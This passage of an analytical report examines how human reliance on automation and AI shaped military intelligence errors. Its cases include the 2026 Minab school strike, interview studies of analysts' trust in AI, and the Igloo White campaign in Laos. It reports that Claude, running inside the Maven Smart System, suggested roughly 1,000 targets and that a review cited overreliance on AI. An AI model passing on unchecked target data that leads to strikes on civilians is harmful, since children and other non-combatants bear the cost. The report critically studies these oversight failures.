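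The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. An American general from outside Central Command then investigated and submitted a report in April, which Central Command had not released by July, according to Cohen's CNN story *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. Almost everything reported about the causes up to then came from anonymous officials, so the details are less certain than those of the four earlier cases.

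The missiles seem to have gone where planners aimed them. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a strike on the base next door had gone astray (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The planners may have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, and no account from American officials suggests that they knew. How the school came to have target coordinates needs explaining.

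### An entry nobody corrected

In 2013 the school building stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school's location beside the base was probably deliberate, since a teachers' union representative told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that more than 30 schools with this name served children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions.

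Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported in March, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that Central Command's staff created the coordinates from outdated information. The information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but accounts differ on what it contained. The New York Times's sources said the school was still recorded within the naval base. According to Newser's summary of The Washington Post's reporting, the building was categorised as a factory and may have been confused with an arms depot. If the school was simply inside an old boundary, an analyst could have corrected the error by redrawing one outline. A separate entry for the building as a factory would mean that somebody had also mistaken what it was used for.

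The agency keeps records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. Analysts still update it largely by hand, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. An automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, more than five years before the strike.

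A manually updated entry stays the same until someone has the time and a reason to change it. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that nobody may review the entry again until commanders consider a strike. Some of the target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, The Decoder reports, so the Minab entry may have been ordinary.

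In 2019 an analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site, but the tool had no link to the official target database and the information never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The Decoder's headline describes the analyst's note as "saying one was a school", but its article mentions only changes at the site. The difference matters because a note that mentioned a school should have settled the question, while one about a new fence would only have given later reviewers a reason to look again.

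The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from 2019, about three years after the fence and the separate entrance had appeared and two years after the play area was visible. It should have shown all three, which means the planners had a picture that contradicted the description in the file. It may even have been the image that prompted the analyst's note. Several accounts treat the imagery's age as a cause of the error, but these dates make that doubtful.

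Either nobody examined the picture closely, or those who did saw what the description had led them to expect. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry, which fits both explanations. Endsley argues that people given an AI recommendation start from it and then look for evidence to confirm it. The same argument would apply equally to a database entry that another analyst wrote more than a decade earlier.

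### Warnings and optional checks

Three sources told CNN that senior officers were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the target-development platform. Commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said they did so out of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

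These warnings concerned the age of the data, and no published account mentions one about a school. Much of the intelligence on Iranian targets was reportedly more than ten years old, so the warnings may have appeared on so many entries that each one was of little use. Suppose ten targets on a list of 1,000 have become civilian sites, and 600 entries carry an age warning, including those ten. Only one in 60 of the warned targets is civilian, so a commander could nearly always ignore a single warning without hitting a civilian site, but would hit all ten by ignoring every warning.

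A team of 20 could recheck the 600 entries in about two eight-hour shifts if each entry took half an hour. The numbers are invented, and a proper check may take much longer. Still, rechecking would probably have delayed the attack by only a few days or weeks, and the United States had some control over the date.

Vetting by the intelligence agencies is meant to catch this kind of error, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting, according to The Decoder.

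If Central Command skipped vetting, the written procedure may be partly at fault. The doctrine requires vetting only for targets that already look doubtful or partly civilian, and a school recorded as a naval building or an arms factory might well appear to be neither. Commanders would then be relying on the file's description to decide whether that description needed checking, so they would be least likely to check the worst errors.

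If the agencies did vet the target and approved it, requiring vetting for every target would not be enough. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have been voting on the accuracy of its own record. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could have offered a more independent opinion, but only if its analysts compared images from after 2016 with older ones. Volume would also have been a problem, since vetting 1,000 targets at the recommended 20 candidates per session would take 50 sessions.

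The no-strike list, which records places that forces may not attack, should have been a further check. AP's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) reported that the list was known to be out of date and that work to update it had stopped. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said the Pentagon had also made a 90 per cent cut to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Those teams had helped to plan strikes and maintain no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official quoted in Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* said that the strike may have resulted from these changes.

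That is plausible but hard to establish. The Pentagon expanded its work on civilian harm in 2022, after the Kabul strike, and the wrong entry went uncorrected even while the teams were fully staffed. The teams may have had no reason to examine Minab until a war with Iran was close, and by then most of the staff had gone. The cuts did not cause the error, but they removed people who might have found it.

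Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Old data can explain the mistake but doesn't excuse it, since the people using the data had reportedly received warnings that it was old.

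### People or AI

Critics suspected within days that AI had played a part. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed in March that the school had been on the American target list but left AI's role an open question.

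*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article published on 18 March, reported that former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the human analysts who had built the target lists. The New York Times's sources also blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but the article says the review listed four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

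AI can contribute to a wrong strike in several ways, so these accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. It almost certainly did not create the original error, because the description of the site predates the fence and therefore Project Maven, which began in 2017. But Maven may have passed the error on. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the software drew on the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, the school could have reappeared as a new recommendation with a priority and a suggested weapon, though no source has said that this happened.

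AI could also have affected the checks. Erfan describes the system as doing work that had taken human analysts hours, which may be what the investigators meant by overreliance. Staff might have skipped a comparison of images because they assumed the software had made one, which would be automation bias. Or the software might have produced targets so quickly that reviewers had little time for each, even if they didn't trust it too much. That would be a staffing problem, which has different remedies.

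To show automation bias, the Pentagon's review would have to establish what the software displayed about the school, which checks staff left out, and whether they would have made those checks without the software. None of this was public by October. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Semafor's on the causes, since it appeared six months later and its sources were closer to the investigation. Even so, nothing published describes what the "overreliance on AI" consisted of. Some sources may also have had interests to protect, since putting part of the blame on the software helps commanders who ignored warnings and hurts supporters of military AI.

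If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, Central Command relied too much on one output of its software and ignored another. The crew of the Vincennes did something similar when they believed a stray IFF reply and overlooked a correct altitude. The pattern at Minab may have been simpler, in that commanders seem to have accepted the outputs that kept the war on schedule and disregarded the ones that would have delayed it. General trust or distrust of machines would not explain this selective use.

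### Whether AI would have caught the error

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had its own website and years of activity online, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Current models can easily search for a site by name and compare two photographs, but only if someone has connected them to the information they need.

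| What AI would have needed | Did it exist? | Was it connected to the target file? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note | Yes | No, the tool had no link to the target database |
| Satellite images from before and after the fence | Yes | Reviewers could ask for a computer comparison if they noticed an anomaly |
| The school's website and business listings | Yes, in public | No account describes an automatic check against them |
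| A way to make commanders pause | Yes, the platform gave warnings about old data | Yes, but commanders reportedly bypassed them |

Without the first three items, a language model asked to summarise the file would have described the site as military. Its summary would have repeated the agency's entry and so had no value as a second source, although it might have looked like one. Albergotti reports that the military's AI was at the time designed mostly for unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on a list.

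According to the experts Albergotti interviewed, human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent any oddities for analysis by computer vision. Whether anyone did so for Minab is unknown. The weakness of this arrangement was that the computer comparison was available mainly to reviewers who already suspected a problem, and a reviewer with an old description and no earlier image beside the new one had little reason to suspect one.

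Some targeting experts have since proposed automatically checking every target against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. If this check flagged nine of the ten civilian sites on the invented list of 1,000 targets, and 5 per cent of the other 990, it would produce about 59 flags, nine of them correct. At half an hour each, people could review them in about 30 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the 600 age warnings. Reviewers would also find a flag containing the word "school" harder to dismiss than one about the age of the data.

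The check would still miss one civilian site in ten. It might do worse in poorly mapped places, and an enemy could list a missile depot as a kindergarten. But it would be cheap, and it would use evidence from outside the military's own database. The claim that AI would have caught the error is a good argument for building such a check. It is not evidence that the AI in use on 28 February made the strikes safer, because nobody had given that AI the task or the data.

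### Where the correct information was

AI had no reported role in four of the five strikes, and the entry for the Minab target was wrong before Maven existed. Before most of the strikes, someone on the American side had seen or known the fact that would have stopped the attack.

| Strike | Correct information | Who had it | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | The embassy had moved | American diplomats | Databases kept the old address and nobody asked the diplomats |
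| Uruzgan, 2010 | There were children in the convoy | Video analysts in Florida | The drone crew doubted them and a weaker version reached the commander |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The coordinates belonged to a hospital | Headquarters staff | Nobody matched the coordinates to the no-strike list |
| Kabul, 2021 | A child was at the scene | Possibly nobody, although the video showed it | The team was looking for an attacker |
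| Minab, 2026 | The site had changed | An analyst in 2019 | The tool had no link to the target database |

Kabul is the exception, since the video contained the evidence but perhaps no one noticed it in time. In the other four cases, a better sensor would have made little difference, because the correct information was already held somewhere less official than the wrong information. In Belgrade it was in diplomats' memories, in Uruzgan in a chat window, and in Minab in a tool that did not pass its data to other systems. The error was in the target folder or in the spoken report to the commander. Software that gathers more data into the folder would help if it also included the less official sources. If it only collected official records faster, the folder would look more complete without being more accurate.

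More time did not prevent these strikes. In the Kunduz case, headquarters had about a minute, the Kabul team had eight hours, and the military had nearly seven years between the analyst's note and the strike on Minab. Those years did not help because no procedure required anyone to reopen the entry.

As with the air defence accidents, hindsight makes these failures look more avoidable than they were, because investigators who search thousands of messages after a wrong strike will often find a sign that someone knew. Analysts probably flag changes at many sites that turn out to be new garages or repainted roofs, and officers probably telephone colleagues with doubts that prove groundless. None of these inquiries counted how often such warnings are right, so their findings cannot establish how much weight commanders should give them.

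It is also not known how many other entries were as wrong as Minab's. The UN mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, and Ynetnews cites an Associated Press satellite analysis that found civilian features visible from the air at other places hit on the same day. The two countries struck 13,000 targets in the first month, so even an error rate of one in 1,000, which would look excellent in a test, would mean 13 wrong targets.

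After a notable strike, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The first two stages, which are more superficial, established within a week that the United States had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, according to Cohen's sources. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the failures went back years and took time to untangle.

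The sources also told Cohen that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to look for similar errors in their own lists.

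## Studies of intelligence analysts and officers

Inquiries into accidents and wrong strikes examine a few events in detail. To learn how people use machines routinely, researchers have to interview them or watch them work, and few have managed to do this inside intelligence agencies. Vogel (2021) wrote in *Big Data, AI, Platforms, and the Future of the U.S. Intelligence Workforce* that hardly any scholars had explored how AI and its users work together in these agencies, or how this affects the knowledge that reaches policymakers. Secrecy is an obvious reason. A researcher may need a security clearance to get in, and people who hold clearances have sometimes preferred not to sign university consent forms.

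*The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) examines problems of collaboration, algorithmic transparency, accountability and management. Transparency is mainly a property of the software, but the other three depend on the organisation around it, which analysts discuss a great deal when they talk about AI.

### Stories about trust

Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, reported early results from interviews with people who had worked in American naval intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, in which an interviewer asks in detail about one particular event, in this case an occasion when the person gained or lost trust in an AI system. The interviews produced nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

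On an aircraft carrier training off Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the officer in charge of the ship's defence, who nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The sailor did not know that, by default, the software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The setting resembles the "unknown, assumed enemy" label on the Vincennes, but this officer had time to compare the report with other intelligence. The officer in effect blamed the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section for the default setting, and stopped trusting them. They needed nearly half the deployment to win that trust back.

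How well people understood the system mattered in eight of the nine stories, including all five about losing trust. The category covered understandability, explainability and feedback together, which makes that count less striking. The case of one signals collector is more informative. The collector had learned that a tool was good at detecting something but poor at identifying it, and used it only for detection. In Lee and See's terms, this was trust with good specificity, and it came from knowing how the system worked.

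In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) returned to the wider set of interviews, which covered 30 incidents from several branches of intelligence. One participant described two incidents and the others described one each. Dorton found 27 occasions when trust in a system depended on what other people had done with it.

| What affected the user's trust | Cases |
|---|---|
| Whether users or experts had helped to develop the system | 10 |
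| Who had supplied or labelled its data, and how well | 7 |
| Whether people not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
| Whether colleagues knew enough to notice its errors | 2 |
| How colleagues used its output | 2 |
| Whether technical help was at hand | 1 |
| Whether users could report problems to the developers | 1 |

One story can contribute several cases, so the 27 cases involving other people may come from fewer than 27 of the 30 stories. Dorton also concedes that some cases may be more about performance than trust. If colleagues feed a system bad data, its output gets worse, and a user who notices is just judging the machine.

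The account of one labelling project shows how this happens. Analysts of very uneven ability had tagged the examples used to train a model. They could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know", and "had to make a call" every time. The developers then trained the model on these labels as if they were all correct. In the warehouse example, the word "possible" was dropped when an analyst's "possible depot" was entered into a database. In the labelling project, the doubt was lost before the model had examined any new images, and no later user could recover it from the model's output.

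Another interviewee's team needed a month or more to work out an answer that an AI system estimated much sooner. By the time the analysts finished, other people had "latched on" to the AI's figure. The analysts would offer a range, which their readers found less satisfying than a single number, and had to persuade those readers to tell their bosses that the earlier figure was wrong. The AI system influenced the people the analysts reported to because its estimate came first, although the analysts themselves did not over-rely on it.

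These interviews cannot measure automation bias, because people can describe only the failures they noticed. An analyst who never learned that a label was wrong cannot report having accepted it. The method therefore probably makes intelligence staff look more sceptical of machines than they are. It also relies on memories that may be years old, and the Vincennes tapes showed how inaccurately an honest crew could remember events after one morning.

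### When the raw data disappears

For *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) interviewed eight more users for 30 to 45 minutes each. Four worked in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare. From these interviews, the earlier ones and 30 publicly recorded AI failures, they drew 53 topics for developers to consider. They claim that each problem occurred at least once but make no claim about how common it is.

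One user complained that the developers had removed the raw data from a new version of a system. People had relied on "little signals" in that data to spot things the AI was missing, and they could no longer do so.

Users' wishes are not always a safe guide, though. MITRE (2024), the non-profit research organisation behind the list, quotes a user who said that "not even the algorithm, but the user interface" would increase their trust, if it looked "pretty sleek". A clear display can help people see evidence they would otherwise miss, but if a new display raises trust while the algorithm stays the same, some of the added trust may be unearned. Another user, who had spent hours a day combing through a tool's reports for anything relevant, sensibly came to use it less because it created more work than it saved.

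### The Army system that units tried to replace

The same complaint on a far larger scale helped change what the US Army buys. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was a collection of software and hardware meant to give Army analysts a single point of access to many intelligence databases. In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical tools. He wrote that the lack of such tools meant missed opportunities and lost lives. Several units, including brigades of the 82nd Airborne Division, asked for Palantir's commercial software.

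Soldiers said that DCGS-A was slow, unreliable and hard to learn, and the Army's own testers agreed with much of this. In August 2012 the Army Test and Evaluation Command found the system effective only with significant limitations, "not suitable" and "not survivable". Suitability covers whether ordinary soldiers can operate the equipment and keep it running, and survivability here largely meant resistance to cyberattack. Earlier that year, the Army had surveyed users of Palantir's software in Afghanistan, and nearly all of them called it effective.

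The Army defended DCGS-A by arguing that it reached many more sources than Palantir's product and did many jobs that product did not. It also worried that Palantir's data would be hard to share with other systems. The units' supporters in Congress gave that worry less sympathy than it deserved, because a brigade that adopts its own tool may get a much better display but make its findings harder for others to use. The 2019 note about the site at Minab was stuck in such a tool.

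In 2016 a federal court ruled that the Army had not properly considered, as the law required, whether commercial products could meet its needs. In 2019 the Army selected Palantir to supply a replacement for part of the system. Neither the ruling, which concerned procurement, nor the user surveys, which measured satisfaction, established whose software led to more accurate intelligence. That would have required giving both to similar units and checking their reports against what turned out to be true.

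The soldiers were mostly rejecting a system that crashed or took too long, so it would be a mistake to call their behaviour algorithm aversion. A commander could have learned much more by treating their resistance as information about the product than as a prejudice to overcome with training.

The Pentagon's operational test office judged a later release of DCGS-A effective, but warned that soldiers needed intensive instruction and constant practice because they soon forgot how to use it. That is a serious drawback for an army unit that spends most of its time away from war.

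### What officers say they would accept

Attitude surveys reach more people than interviews and can cover uses of AI that do not exist yet. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, has surveyed officers at the American war colleges, which educate them for senior posts. In some of this work he used choice experiments, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. Their judgments show which features matter more to them, whereas an ordinary questionnaire would let them approve of every good one.

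The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose and close human supervision. They also gave weight to protecting civilians and their own troops, mission success and outside regulation. Lushenko also reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that officers could support the use of a technology they did not trust. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found that cadets' trust depended on similar conditions, which counts against the idea that young people will accept AI partners simply because they grew up with computers.

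Officers can support a system they do not trust without contradicting themselves. They may think that a doubtful tool is better than none, or that the enemy will use one anyway. High support in a survey is therefore weak evidence of how closely officers would check the system's output.

The preference for non-lethal uses is harder to apply to intelligence. Most respondents would presumably consider software that labels trucks acceptable because it is not a weapon, but in the warehouse example that software's error led to a strike. If officers are cautious only about the weapon at the end of the process, they may be least careful at the stages where a mistake is easiest to correct.

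Questionnaire respondents can also insist on close human supervision without having to find reviewers, give them time, or clear hundreds of alerts by a deadline. The experiments that measured people's reliance on advice are a better guide to behaviour.

### A shift in front of the screen

Drone crews are among the few people in military intelligence whom researchers have been able to observe. A pilot and a sensor operator fly a Predator or Reaper, usually with help from a mission intelligence coordinator. The coordinator exchanges typed messages with analysts called screeners, who watch the same video in a unit that may be thousands of miles away. One screener types what the team sees, such as "two adult males, one motorcycle". Colleagues may check this description by replaying the video or capturing a still image, and analysts later turn the typed log and the images into a report.

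A chat message leaves little space to express doubt, and a screener who waits to be sure may send it too late to help. Anyone who relays the message can also change it, as happened with reports of children in the Uruzgan convoy. The finished report may read as a single observation even if the people watching disagreed.

Timothy Cullen, an Air Force officer, studied Reaper crews for a 2011 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The crews he described coped with the work partly by using chat windows and extra displays that the designers of the original control station had not planned for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Remote Split* (2017) that drone operations had spread human labour across many places, although the aircraft looked unmanned. Both accounts fit the theory that automation changes people's work more than it removes it. Ethnography is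 good at showing this because observers see improvised tools and private agreements that no manual mentions. However, an observer can follow only a few crews, and the Air Force decides which rooms they may enter and what the thesis may include.

Long watches are dull, and in a 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues, 92 per cent of Predator crew members reported moderate to total boredom. When Wayne Chappelle and other Air Force medical researchers later surveyed drone crews about stress, the main complaints included long hours, shift work and staff shortages. The limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described are a good reason to hand some of this watching to software.

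Some time that looks wasted may still be useful, because a screener who has watched a compound for six hours knows who usually comes and goes. An Air Force unit could test whether losing that knowledge outweighs the benefit of a rested screener. It could give one group a full recording and another only the 20 seconds around each alert, then ask both what was unusual.

### Whether automation leaves time to think

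Proponents usually promise that software will do the dull work and free analysts for harder questions. The ISR Research Task Force wanted the Air Force to prepare for this by teaching analysts "how to think" instead of "what to think". *The Analytic Edge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that tools will give analysts more "strategic bandwidth". Deloitte's *The future of intelligence analysis* estimates how much working time widespread AI could free. This estimate is a consultancy's projection of potential savings. Measuring actual savings would require recording how analysts spent their days before and after they got the tools.

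Machines can almost certainly do some tasks that no number of people could. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a National Security Agency programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort through millions of intercepted messages and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The programme increases coverage more than it saves analysts time, since nobody would have listened to most of those messages anyway. It also means analysts will not normally look at the messages the machine ranks as irrelevant.

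The number of AI projects has grown. Blanchard (2023) cites a 2019 CIA statement that the agency was working on more than 100 AI initiatives. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports a speech in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. A project may be anything from an abandoned trial to a tool that everyone uses, so these totals don't measure hours saved.

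Ellis also announced in April 2026 that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency plans to put AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts already use. They would sort material, identify trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and help draft key judgments. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

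Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and many busy readers read no further. Deciding what they should be, and how confidently to state them, is arguably the hardest thinking an analyst does. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is true of this work if analysts write the judgments themselves and ask a model only to tidy the prose. If the model proposes the judgments first, analysts are reviewing conclusions they didn't reach, and Endsley's concern about people who start from the machine's answer applies directly.

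AI could help check the draft against professional standards, especially for tedious problems such as missing source references. It would be a weaker check on the reasoning if the same model had written the draft, because it might miss its own mistakes. The earlier calculation about reviewers who share a database also applies to software.

CIA writers expect checking AI systems' work to become a large part of an intelligence officer's job. In *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the agency's journal, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) describe a first phase in which officers move from collecting and processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. They present this as progress towards more strategic work, but overseeing and verifying is supervisory control and has the same known difficulties. The article is also a vision of the future that assumes substantial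 advances in AI.

Verification is slow because intelligence readers need to know where information comes from and whether the analysis is objective. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how anyone can verify that a language model's summary is objective, free of political considerations and traceable to its sources, even when the system retrieves documents before it answers. Retrieval makes tracing easier, but a system can still cite a real document that does not support its sentence.

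Suppose a summary takes an analyst six hours to write by hand, or two hours with a draft from a model, before any checking. The draft contains 60 factual statements, and checking each one against its source takes three minutes. Checking them all takes three hours, so the analyst saves one hour out of six. Checking only ten takes half an hour, so the analyst saves three and a half hours. But if three of the 60 statements are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss all three 57 per cent of the time.

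Better models could change these numbers a great deal by making fewer errors and quoting the exact passage behind each statement. Analysts who write without a model also make mistakes, but they have read the sources and can often answer a commander's follow-up question without reopening them. A comparison of writing time alone would leave out this benefit.

CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* describes research across British intelligence and assessment bodies during seven months of 2023 and 2024. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study to find out how staff should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. The study uses "AI-enriched" for any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, so the term covers both a report whose author used software to find one intercept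 and a report that a language model largely wrote. A minister who sees only the label would not know whether to worry that the software missed a document or that it invented one.

### Skills

Two of the cases Dorton counted concern lost skills. In both, interviewees reported that colleagues had come to depend on the AI and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge needed to judge it. One interviewee said that the human specialists in the loop were becoming less skilled and "aren't able to pick out errors". The interviewees trusted the system less because nobody around them would notice if it went wrong.

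This is what Bainbridge feared for the second generation of plant operators, and the interviewees were in a position to see it. The evidence is still thin, because they were judging colleagues whom nobody had tested, and experienced staff in many professions believe that newcomers know less than they themselves once did. The newcomers may also have been better at tasks their senior colleagues never had to do.

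How analysts become experts is poorly understood. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts about the decisions they make during a task. They argue that designers need to know how people gain expertise so that AI does not hinder that process. Interviews with so few people can reveal a way of working that a designer had not thought of, but they cannot show how many years of routine searching it takes to learn it, or whether a good simulator would teach it as well.

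The answer matters most for new analysts. Analysts who spent ten years reading intercepts before the software arrived may check its summaries well for the rest of their careers, and an agency that looked only at them would conclude that its supervision of the software was sound. The agency could detect a problem earlier by having recent recruits and veterans do a few hundred items without the software each year and comparing their scores.

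## Measured output: sensor networks, targeting cells and exercises

Armed forces seldom test their analysts in that way. They more often judge a system by figures its users already collect, such as trucks destroyed, targets struck in a day or plans written in an hour. These figures measure a unit's *output*, but not whether that output was correct or what effect it had on the enemy (its *outcome*). From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force ran a computerised campaign over Laos that produced a great deal of output but very little reliable information about accuracy or outcome.

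### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South through Laos, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, footpaths, rivers and pipelines. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, concluded that bombing North Vietnam had failed. He adopted a plan from Jason, a scientific study group, to detect traffic on the trail electronically and attack it from the air. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, describes the plan's results.

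The system, code-named Igloo White, had three parts, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail, other aircraft circled overhead to relay the signals, and a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, used the signals to identify targets. Acoustic sensors detected engine noise, and seismic sensors detected ground vibrations. Correll's magazine history, *Igloo White*, puts the number of sensors at 20,000.

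Crews planted the sensors in strings along known stretches of road. When the sensors in a string went off one after another, analysts could work out which way a convoy was going and how fast. Suppose two sensors are 400 metres apart and trucks pass the second one 80 seconds after the first. The convoy is moving at 5 metres a second, so in ten minutes it should be 3 kilometres further on. An aircraft can bomb that point without its crew seeing a truck. But if the drivers stop for two minutes, the bombs fall 600 metres ahead of them.

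The Air Force called its version of this technique Commando Bolt and used it at night. Crews often saw little but the flashes of their own bombs. Major General Alton Slay directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, the American air command for the war. He doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed "a single truck".

### 46,000 trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. Its highest claim was more than 19,000 in 1970–71, which it later reduced by 1,500 under stricter criteria. Yet the convoys kept running. According to Nalty, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, about a third of the corrected claim for 1970–71.

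Imports do not set a strict upper limit on the claims, because North Vietnam already had trucks and a truck could be counted four times if crews damaged it on four nights and mechanics repaired it in between. North Vietnam also ordered many more trucks in 1971. Nalty thinks it was more likely preparing for its March 1972 invasion of the South than replacing losses, because imports of all kinds nearly tripled and most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack. The import figures could therefore support the claims or undermine them, depending on why North Vietnam ordered the trucks.

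The Air Force never properly checked the count because it had hardly any way to do so. The United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into Laos, jungle hid the roads, and anti-aircraft guns kept aircraft high. Analysts had little evidence beyond lists of explosions, which could mislead in either direction. For example, one type of cluster bomb kept exploding at random for up to half an hour and looked like gunfire from the air, so a successful attack on an anti-aircraft gun could look like a failure.

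In November 1967, before the sensor campaign had properly begun, pilots reported destroying 531 trucks in Laos. William Sullivan, the American ambassador there, forecast that at this rate the trail's whole fleet would be gone by the end of the year, according to the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967*. The forecast clearly failed, which was an early sign that the figures were wrong and a check on them that did not depend on counting more explosions. By 1970 the White House was asking about supplies instead of trucks. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted the CIA's best estimate of how much the campaign had stopped, and his request led to the CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970).

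### How the enemy adapted

A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his side could tell when an aircraft was planting sensors because it dived at a shallower angle and the objects seemed to fall more slowly than bombs. Soldiers could then search the area and destroy the sensors, avoid them, or play recorded truck noises near them. The recordings would waste bombs and also raise the number of detections, so anyone who judged the network by its detections would think it was working better.

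Drivers also took advantage of the Air Force's timetable. Day crews tended to land in the late afternoon, when the mechanics changed shifts, and the gunships that hunted trucks at night had to wait for darkness. Convoys ran with little risk in the hours between. This gap came from how the Air Force had organised its people around the sensors, so better sensors would not have closed it.

The sensors also covered only the roads the Americans already knew about. When North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery in 1972, General Lucius Clay, commander of the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the network had missed so much of the build-up. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that much of it had probably come by undiscovered routes. He blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the road network, not the sensors themselves. This was a campaign-wide error of omission that a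 count of detections could not have revealed.

An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic before the attack. Both accounts can be true, because more trucks than usual might mean either another season of infiltration or a full invasion, and analysts could not tell which from the number of trucks.

### What the campaign achieved

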